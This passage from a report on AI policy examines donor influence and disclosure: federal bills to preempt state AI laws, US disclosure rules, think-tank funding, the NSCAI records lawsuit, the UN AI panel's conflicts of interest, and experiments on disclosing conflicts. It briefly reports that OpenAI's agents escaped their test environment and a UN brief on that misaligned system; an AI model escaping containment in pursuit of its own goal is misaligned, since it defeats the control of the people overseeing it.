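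The administration also directly pressured Republicans in states such as Florida and Utah, according to MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026). In March it sent Congress a framework that would override state laws on developers' liability without creating a new regulator. Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Would Preempt State Laws* (2026) reported that the technology industry praised the framework and that Congress had not reached agreement.

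Nathan Leamer, who runs Leading the Future's advocacy arm, told TechCrunch (*The race to regulate AI sparks shutdown*) that the group supported an override even without new federal consumer protections, because existing laws on fraud and product liability were enough. The industry's donors could not get such an override through a Republican Congress, even though they had the president's support and more money than their opponents.

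The proposals changed from June 2026, when Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have suspended state laws on AI model development for three years and put much of their content into federal law, including safety plans, incident reports and whistleblower protection. It also added audits every six months. State attorneys general could help enforce the federal law, according to the *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026) from Trahan's office. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group thought the draft did too little about advanced AI. Jung (2026), in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, argues that no override of state laws can pass without a bargain between the parties.

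A revised version, the FRONTIER Act, followed in July with three sponsors from each party. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), a release from Obernolte's office, Representative Scott Peters credited "researchers, experts, and civil society advocates" with improving the bill. Another sponsor, Erin Houchin, cited that week's news that OpenAI's agents had escaped from their test environment.

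Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group whose president, Brad Carson, also co-founded Public First, agreed that the sponsors had addressed some of its complaints. But the group's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* lists what had got worse or was still missing. The override of state law no longer had an end date, and it would begin at once, although the federal system of private auditors would take years to set up. Whistleblowers had no channel for reporting violations. Bullock had already judged the June draft the best federal safety framework yet proposed, but harmful on balance because it overrode so much state law.

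Senate negotiators had a tougher draft by September. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a duty of care for AI companies and a federal power to stop releases, again in exchange for overriding the states. That power goes beyond anything in SB 53 or the amended RAISE Act. On 19 November, Trahan published a summary of another version of the FRONTIER Act and promised the full text later, according to Targeted News Service. Congress had not passed any of these bills by then.

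The federal drafts include provisions that both sets of donors want. The industry's main demand, an override of state laws, appears in every version. The safety plans, incident reports and audits come largely from the state laws, and so in part from groups that safety donors fund. The industry could not pass an override alone, and safety groups have not persuaded Congress to adopt the state rules without one.

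## What must be disclosed, and whether disclosure works

Outsiders can judge what donors did for the Iran agreement or California's AI law only from the available records. Citizens for a Nuclear Free Iran never had to name its donors, and several groups on both sides of the AI bills can lobby without naming theirs. Critics of donor influence therefore usually ask for more disclosure first. Whether that would help depends on how much the law already requires groups to disclose, and on how readers respond once they know who paid.

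### What American law makes public

Congress wrote its disclosure rules at different times for different purposes, so what the public can learn about a gift depends heavily on which channel the donor uses.

| Vehicle or activity | What the public can see | What stays private |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Private foundation | Its assets, its own donors, and the recipient, amount and purpose of each grant | How the recipient divided the money between projects |
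| Public charity or advocacy nonprofit | Total income and spending, top salaries, larger grants to other American groups | Donors' names |
| Donor-advised fund | The sponsoring charity's totals and the groups it paid | Whose account each grant came from |
| Limited liability company | Nothing about its giving | Everything the owner does not choose to publish |
| Lobbying | The client, the subject, the money spent, and the chambers or agencies contacted | Which officials the lobbyist met, and briefings that do not count as lobbying |
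| Foreign agents | Contracts, payments and political activities for a foreign client | Grants that come without a foreign client's direction or request |
| Witnesses before Congress | In the House, related money from the federal government or foreign governments | Private donors; the Senate has no equivalent rule for all its committees |
| Federal advisory committees | Members' names, notice of meetings, minutes and papers | Most members' financial interests, which they report in confidence |

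Disclosure rules treat similar conflicts of interest differently. An analyst who testifies to the House about missiles must report a related grant from Norway, but not one from Lockheed Martin. A donor who wants privacy can give through a donor-advised fund, and nearly half of Horizon's recorded grant money came this way.

The records also come late. A foundation that made a grant in January 2026 can, with an extension, wait until November 2027 to report it. Coefficient Giving publishes most of its grants much sooner, but it does so by choice and could stop.

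### Following one grant

Coefficient Giving's $36 million grant to Redwood Research, which examined the Hugging Face break-in for OpenAI, shows the limits of disclosure. TNW called it "the grant that bought the investigation", but the records cannot establish that.

If the money came from Moskovitz and Tuna, as most of Coefficient Giving's does, it probably passed through Good Ventures, whose tax returns list its grants. But Coefficient Giving also handles other donors' money, so a grant in its name may have come from them. Redwood is a charity, and its public tax return shows its income but not its donors' names or which project a particular gift paid for. No law requires Redwood or OpenAI to publish the terms on which Redwood got access.

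Readers of any investigation into OpenAI would most want to know whether the investigator's donors stood to gain from OpenAI's embarrassment. Moskovitz and Tuna have not named the nonprofit that now holds their stake in Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, so readers cannot trace the financial ties far enough to find out.

Grants to large think tanks are harder to follow. Open Philanthropy's $16 million for RAND in 2023 is public, and so are RAND's papers on AI. But RAND credits gifts from unnamed supporters for its study of how AI companies influence policy, so outsiders can't tell whether any of the $16 million paid for it.

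### The Quincy Institute's count

The Quincy Institute, a Washington think tank that favours military restraint, has tried to combine these scattered records in its Think Tank Funding Tracker, which covers the top 50 American foreign policy think tanks. At the institute's panel on the results, *Think Tank Funding in America* (2025), Nick Cleveland-Stout said these think tanks had received $110 million from foreign governments and $35 million from defence companies over five years. The United Arab Emirates, Britain and Qatar were the largest government donors.

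Eighteen of the 50 think tanks disclosed nothing about their donors, according to On Think Tanks' *Do US think tanks have a financial disclosure problem?* (2025), an article by one of the study's co-authors. The largest group disclosed something but left out names or amounts, or published lists irregularly. The totals for foreign government and contractor funding are therefore minimums. The 32 think tanks that disclosed anything averaged about $690,000 a year each in disclosed funding from foreign governments and $220,000 from contractors.

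Quincy's panel also heard that the US government gave the same think tanks $1.5 billion, mostly through the Defense Department. That is about ten times as much as foreign governments and contractors gave combined, though it gets less attention. Much of it presumably went to RAND, which does research under contract. Still, when the department pays for a study of its own weapons, it has at least as much interest in the findings as the company that builds them.

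Quincy publishes a list of its own donors. It started in 2019 with $500,000 each from foundations of the liberal financier George Soros and the libertarian industrialist Charles Koch. The three totals cover governments and contractors but leave out foundations, which supply much of Quincy's money. A group that depended on one billionaire's foundation would therefore look more independent than one with a small Norwegian grant. This is a reason to count foundations too, but the figures for governments and contractors are still useful.

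American think tanks also disclose their funding less often than those abroad. In On Think Tanks' 2025 survey, 35 per cent of North American respondents disclosed their funding sources, compared with 67 per cent in Asia and 58 per cent in Africa. Think tanks chose whether to answer, so the percentages are rough.

Donors can usually find out who else funds an organisation, but readers can't. Michael Hartmann, who spent almost 20 years on the programme staff of the conservative Bradley Foundation, told Quincy's panel that foundations normally ask applicants to name their other supporters on the application form. Some names reassured him and his colleagues, while others led them to ask more questions. Hartmann thought readers should be able to make the same judgments, and called a funder's identity "relevant" but "not dispositive".

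### The AI commission behind closed doors

The rule on federal advisory committees has been tested directly in AI policy. In 2018 Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence to recommend how the United States should develop AI for defence and security. Eric Schmidt chaired it, and the other 14 members included executives from Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle, as well as Jason Matheny, who then ran CSET.

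The commission met in private. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a Washington nonprofit, asked for the commission's records and got no answer, so it sued in September 2019. EPIC's *Complaint for Injunctive, Mandamus, and Declaratory Relief* (2019) relied mainly on two laws. The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request records an agency holds. The Federal Advisory Committee Act requires certain advisory bodies to announce their meetings, let the public in and publish their papers without waiting for a request.

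Judge Trevor McFadden ruled on the first law that December, and the commission had to start handing over records. The government had argued that the commission was exempt, although the text of the law seemed to cover it. EPIC's *VICTORY* (2019) quotes McFadden as writing that "like a stranger offering candy to a child", the government was inviting the court not to read the law literally.

Public access to the meetings was still unresolved. Lawfare quoted a commentator who complained that outsiders could learn only that the members had met and were not yet releasing any recommendations. On 1 June 2020 McFadden ruled that the second law applied as well. Bloomberg Law's *AI Panel Led by Former Google Head Must Meet in Open* (2020) reports that he ruled this way because the members were not federal employees.

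The commission streamed its first public meeting on 20 July 2020. By then it had given EPIC thousands of pages, according to EPIC's *AI Commission Holds First Public Meeting* (2020). They included a report on best practices for advisory commissions, which the members had received in early 2019. EPIC (2020) pointed out that the report made no recommendations about transparency or public participation. The two sides settled in July 2021, and EPIC (2021) counted the case as a win.

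EPIC won, but so late that the public could watch only about the last eight months of the commission's roughly two years of work, which ended with a final report in March 2021. At the first open meeting, the members voted unanimously for their recommendations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *National Security Commission on AI Votes Unanimously on Recommendations* (2020). They may simply have agreed, or they may have settled their differences in private beforehand.

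The rulings also did not make the members' finances public. In 2022 CNBC reported that Schmidt had invested in AI start-ups while chairing the commission, without the public knowing. People at an open meeting can hear the chairman recommend more government spending on AI without learning what he owns. For them to learn that, Congress would have to make advisers' financial declarations public, as it does for senior officials.

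### The United Nations panel

No court could give the same order to the United Nations. The General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members in February 2026. In *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*, Guterres said the UN had chosen them from more than 2,600 candidates after a review by three UN bodies.

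Governments broadly agreed that technology companies should have no power over the UN's AI panel, but they could not agree on detailed rules. Oweke, who had represented 134 developing countries in UN talks on AI, explains in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that governments passed a vague resolution and left the panel's leaders to write its procedures. Governments did set the conflict-of-interest rules for the UN's climate panel. Oweke also notes that four of the AI panel's 40 members have their main job at a large American technology company.

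The UN's *Panel Members* publicly lists the members' employers, which include Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Meta and Salesforce. Microsoft is a major investor in OpenAI, and Google is a major investor in Anthropic. Ukraine expressed concern about a different kind of conflict at the panel's appointment, involving an expert whom Russia had nominated, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*.

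In July 2026 the panel published a preliminary report that named its funders as Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, whose money comes from the fortune of eBay's founder. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) objected in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that the report gave no funding amounts or conditions and no declarations of members' interests. They said these omissions were not evidence of capture. They also noted that the report gave much more space to catastrophic risk than to the harm AI already does, and that this emphasis matched the research of some prominent members.

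The article followed its own recommendation. It disclosed that Virginia Dignum had served on the UN body that proposed the panel, and its publisher disclosed a grant from the Omidyar Network, so readers could take both into account.

The UN's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) announced the panel's brief on the OpenAI break-in, published on 21 September. The panel found that an AI system had a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it, and an environment that allowed it to. It warned that stopping this incident did not show that people could reliably control more capable agents.

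Four days later the British newspaper Byline Times published Nafeez Ahmed's investigation of the panel, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (2026). Ahmed reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed the AI companies it was assessing, and that the UN had acknowledged conflicts of interest.

At least one such tie had been public for more than a year. Yoshua Bengio, the panel's co-chair, founded LawZero, a nonprofit that works on safer AI. Its first donors included Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic, and Open Philanthropy, an early funder of OpenAI.

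The UN requires members to disclose every financial, professional or personal interest that could create a conflict, according to its *FAQ*. Kahl (2026), in *One Expert, Many Seats*, cites the panel as an example of good practice and reports that officials assessed these declarations before the nominations and agreed on safeguards where necessary, including recusal. If so, acknowledging conflicts may mean little more than that members filled in their forms honestly.

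But they filled them in for the UN. Readers of the September brief would need to know who drafted it and whether anyone with a stake in OpenAI or its rivals recused themselves. The UN does not review or approve the panel's findings, which protects the panel from governments but makes members' recusal more important.

It is also unclear which way these ties would influence the brief. An investor in OpenAI would have wanted a gentler brief, while a donor who fears AI might welcome an alarming one. An investor in Anthropic might welcome an account of a rival's failure, but the panel blamed current training methods in general, which does little to promote Anthropic.

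### Questions in Parliament and bills in Congress

Kahl describes a similar gap in Britain. In April 2025 the government announced a £720,000 contract, without competition, for Mila, the Quebec institute that Bengio founded. Mila was to support the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chaired. Officials assessed the conflicts of interest, as the law requires. When a member of the House of Lords asked them to publish the assessment or a summary, a minister answered that the law required them only to confirm that they had done one.

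Bengio also advises the Alignment Project, a government research programme that granted LawZero up to £697,756. In answer to another Lords question, the government said the advisory board had no part in choosing grants. It did not say what interests the board's members had declared or who had stood aside, though the question had asked both. Kahl stresses that these are questions for the institutions, not accusations against Bengio. Publishing a summary would answer most of the questions at almost no cost.

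The proposals in Congress are about elections and foreign money. Democrats have repeatedly introduced the DISCLOSE Act, which would require groups that spend on elections to name donors of $10,000 or more. It would probably reveal more about the donors to Build American AI and Public First Action if those groups paid for campaign advertisements. The Fighting Foreign Influence Act, which has had sponsors from both parties, would require nonprofits to report large gifts from foreign governments and political parties. Neither bill would have required RAND to disclose whose gifts paid for its study.

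### What donors fear

The best argument against compulsory disclosure comes from the civil rights movement. In 1956 Alabama demanded the names of the NAACP's members in the state. The organisation refused, and a state court fined it $100,000. Members whose names had become public earlier had lost their jobs and received threats. In NAACP v. Alabama (1958) the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that forcing the organisation to hand over its membership list would violate its members' freedom of association.

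The court extended this protection to large donors in Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta (2021). California required charities to name their major donors confidentially to the state attorney general, but the state had accidentally put nearly 2,000 of these lists online. The justices struck down the requirement by six votes to three because the state was collecting far more names than its fraud investigations needed. The foundation that sued belongs to Charles Koch's political network, but the American Civil Liberties Union and the NAACP's legal defence fund supported its side.

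The ruling does not protect all political money from disclosure. In 2010 the court upheld disclosure for election advertisements by eight votes to one, so something like the DISCLOSE Act might survive a legal challenge, but a law that made every policy group publish the names of all its donors probably would not.

In 2025, OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it, showing AI groups how a powerful company might use questions about donors. Elon Musk was suing OpenAI at the time over its plan to become a more conventional company. Nathan Calvin of Encode, which co-sponsored California's SB 53, said a sheriff's deputy served him with a subpoena at home. In it, OpenAI asked for private messages about the bill and information about Musk. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode had filed a brief on Musk's side of the lawsuit and that the company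 wanted to know who was funding such groups. Calvin said Musk was not funding Encode.

OpenAI had a legitimate question about whether Musk funded Encode, and it could have found the answer in a published donor list without a subpoena. Publishing the list would not have justified OpenAI's demand for messages about a state bill. It would also have given OpenAI the names of Encode's other donors, some of whom might have needed OpenAI's business or wanted a job there.

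Very rich donors can usually, but not always, protect themselves. In August 2025 President Trump said that George Soros and his son should face racketeering charges over their support for protests. If the government threatens donors, publishing their names can help it choose targets.

A high disclosure threshold would address much of this objection. Someone who gives $200 to Encode has almost no influence on it and a good reason to want privacy, while someone who provides a tenth of a think tank's income can influence what it studies. A law covering only such large donors would expose far fewer people than California's did. The law could also let donors stay anonymous if they showed a judge evidence of threats.

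### When disclosure makes advice worse

Disclosure can also have the opposite of its intended effect. In 2005 Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore published an experiment in which students estimated the value of the coins in a jar. The estimators saw the jar briefly from a distance and earned more for accurate guesses. Other students, acting as advisers, examined the jar closely and sent each estimator a suggested figure.

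Some advisers earned more when the estimator was accurate. Others earned more when the estimator guessed too high, and in half of those cases the estimator knew this. Advisers with no conflict suggested about $16 on average, those with a hidden conflict about $20, and those with a disclosed conflict about $24.

Estimators discounted the advice when the conflict was disclosed, but not enough. Their average guesses were about $14 without a conflict, $17 with a hidden one and $18 with a disclosed one. Estimators did worse and advisers earned more when the conflict was disclosed. The researchers suggested that advisers may feel free to exaggerate once they have given a warning, or may exaggerate to make up for the discount they expect.

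Later experiments by Sunita Sah, Loewenstein and Cain showed that people who heard about a conflict of interest directly from an adviser trusted the advice less but felt more pressure to follow it, partly because refusing would look like an accusation. The pressure eased when a third party disclosed the conflict or when people could decide in private. A public database, such as Quincy's, meets both conditions.

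The students could not choose a different adviser, and the advisers had no reputation to lose. Officials can compare several think tanks, and an analyst who exaggerates may not be invited back. But an official with a week to write an options paper is in much the same position as the students who saw the jar from a distance. If everyone who has studied the issue closely has the same funder, knowing the funder's name does not tell the official how much to adjust their advice.

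Disclosure seems to work better when people can still refuse the conflict. In a separate experiment by Sah and Loewenstein, advisers who would have to disclose a conflict were more likely to turn it down. MIT's dealings with Epstein suggest institutions behave the same way. After his conviction, senior administrators allowed further gifts on the understanding that they would be small and unpublicised. If the university had been required to announce the gifts, it would probably have refused them.

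Academics are experimenting with stricter disclosure rules. One competition law association has a new disclosure policy, and Andy Shi, the managing editor of the University of Chicago's ProMarket, began an interview about it by disclosing that his boss, Luigi Zingales, had just published a paper on conflicts of interest. Think tanks have no common disclosure code, though the On Think Tanks article reports that some of their staff have discussed one.

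### Other remedies

Tucker and colleagues write, "Transparency reveals influence; structural separation is what limits it." The simplest form of separation is recusal, in which people with a stake in a question leave it to others. The European Medicines Agency publishes each expert's declaration of interests in a searchable database, while the UN's climate panel has a committee review declarations in confidence. Tucker and colleagues want the UN's AI panel to publish its declarations and set up a standing committee with rules on recusal.

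Nobody may join the scientific panel for the European Union's AI law while working for, or under contract to, a company that provides AI models or systems. *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel*, from the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, argues that companies have put so much money into think tanks and universities that nobody can "actively manage" the resulting conflicts of interest. If so, banning employees and contractors leaves most of the problem in place, but banning everyone who ever took company money would exclude many of the people who understand the technology. Recusing experts from particular questions loses less expertise, but it only works if someone else decides when they must step aside.

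Pooled funds are meant to keep a grantee from trying to please any single donor. Tucker and colleagues recommend them for the UN panel, so that no government's contribution pays for a particular report. But pooling can hide a donor without reducing that donor's influence. White House officials knew that Schmidt was funding a fellow who was paid through a common fund. The nuclear consortium's members, one of them anonymous, still make their own decisions. A pool would separate donors from grantees only if an independent panel chose the grants and the members funded whatever it chose.

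The length and terms of a grant may matter more than its source. Estefanía Terán Valdez of On Think Tanks told Quincy's panel that short grants for specific projects limit what a think tank can study, even if they come from many donors. She cited a survey of 297 think tanks in 95 countries, in which one in five got at least 80 per cent of its money from a single donor. A five- or ten-year grant that researchers may spend as they like should reduce self-censorship, but it does not reduce perspective filtering, because the donor still chooses the think tank.

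METR has tried to depend less on any one donor. Its predecessor received about $1.5 million from Open Philanthropy in 2022, according to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, and METR's newer donors include the Pew Charitable Trusts, which are not among the usual AI safety funders. But METR still needs companies' permission to test unreleased models.

Public money would make researchers answerable to elected governments instead of billionaires, but governments have their own interests and can also stop paying. In March 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced that the United States was cancelling 83 per cent of the programmes run by its aid agency, which had funded research groups in many countries. The National Endowment for Democracy, which supports think tanks abroad, sued the government for $167 million it said it was owed. Public funders also sometimes work with private donors. *Who Funds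 the Watchdogs* points out that the National Science Foundation ran its $10.9 million AI safety programme in partnership with Open Philanthropy.

Congress could combine several of these remedies for investigations of AI companies by charging the companies a fee and letting a public body choose the investigators. American banks already pay fees to the federal agencies that examine them. If AI companies did the same, safety donors would no longer need to fund the investigators. The public body would need protection from lobbying, and its staff would need to publish their shareholdings.
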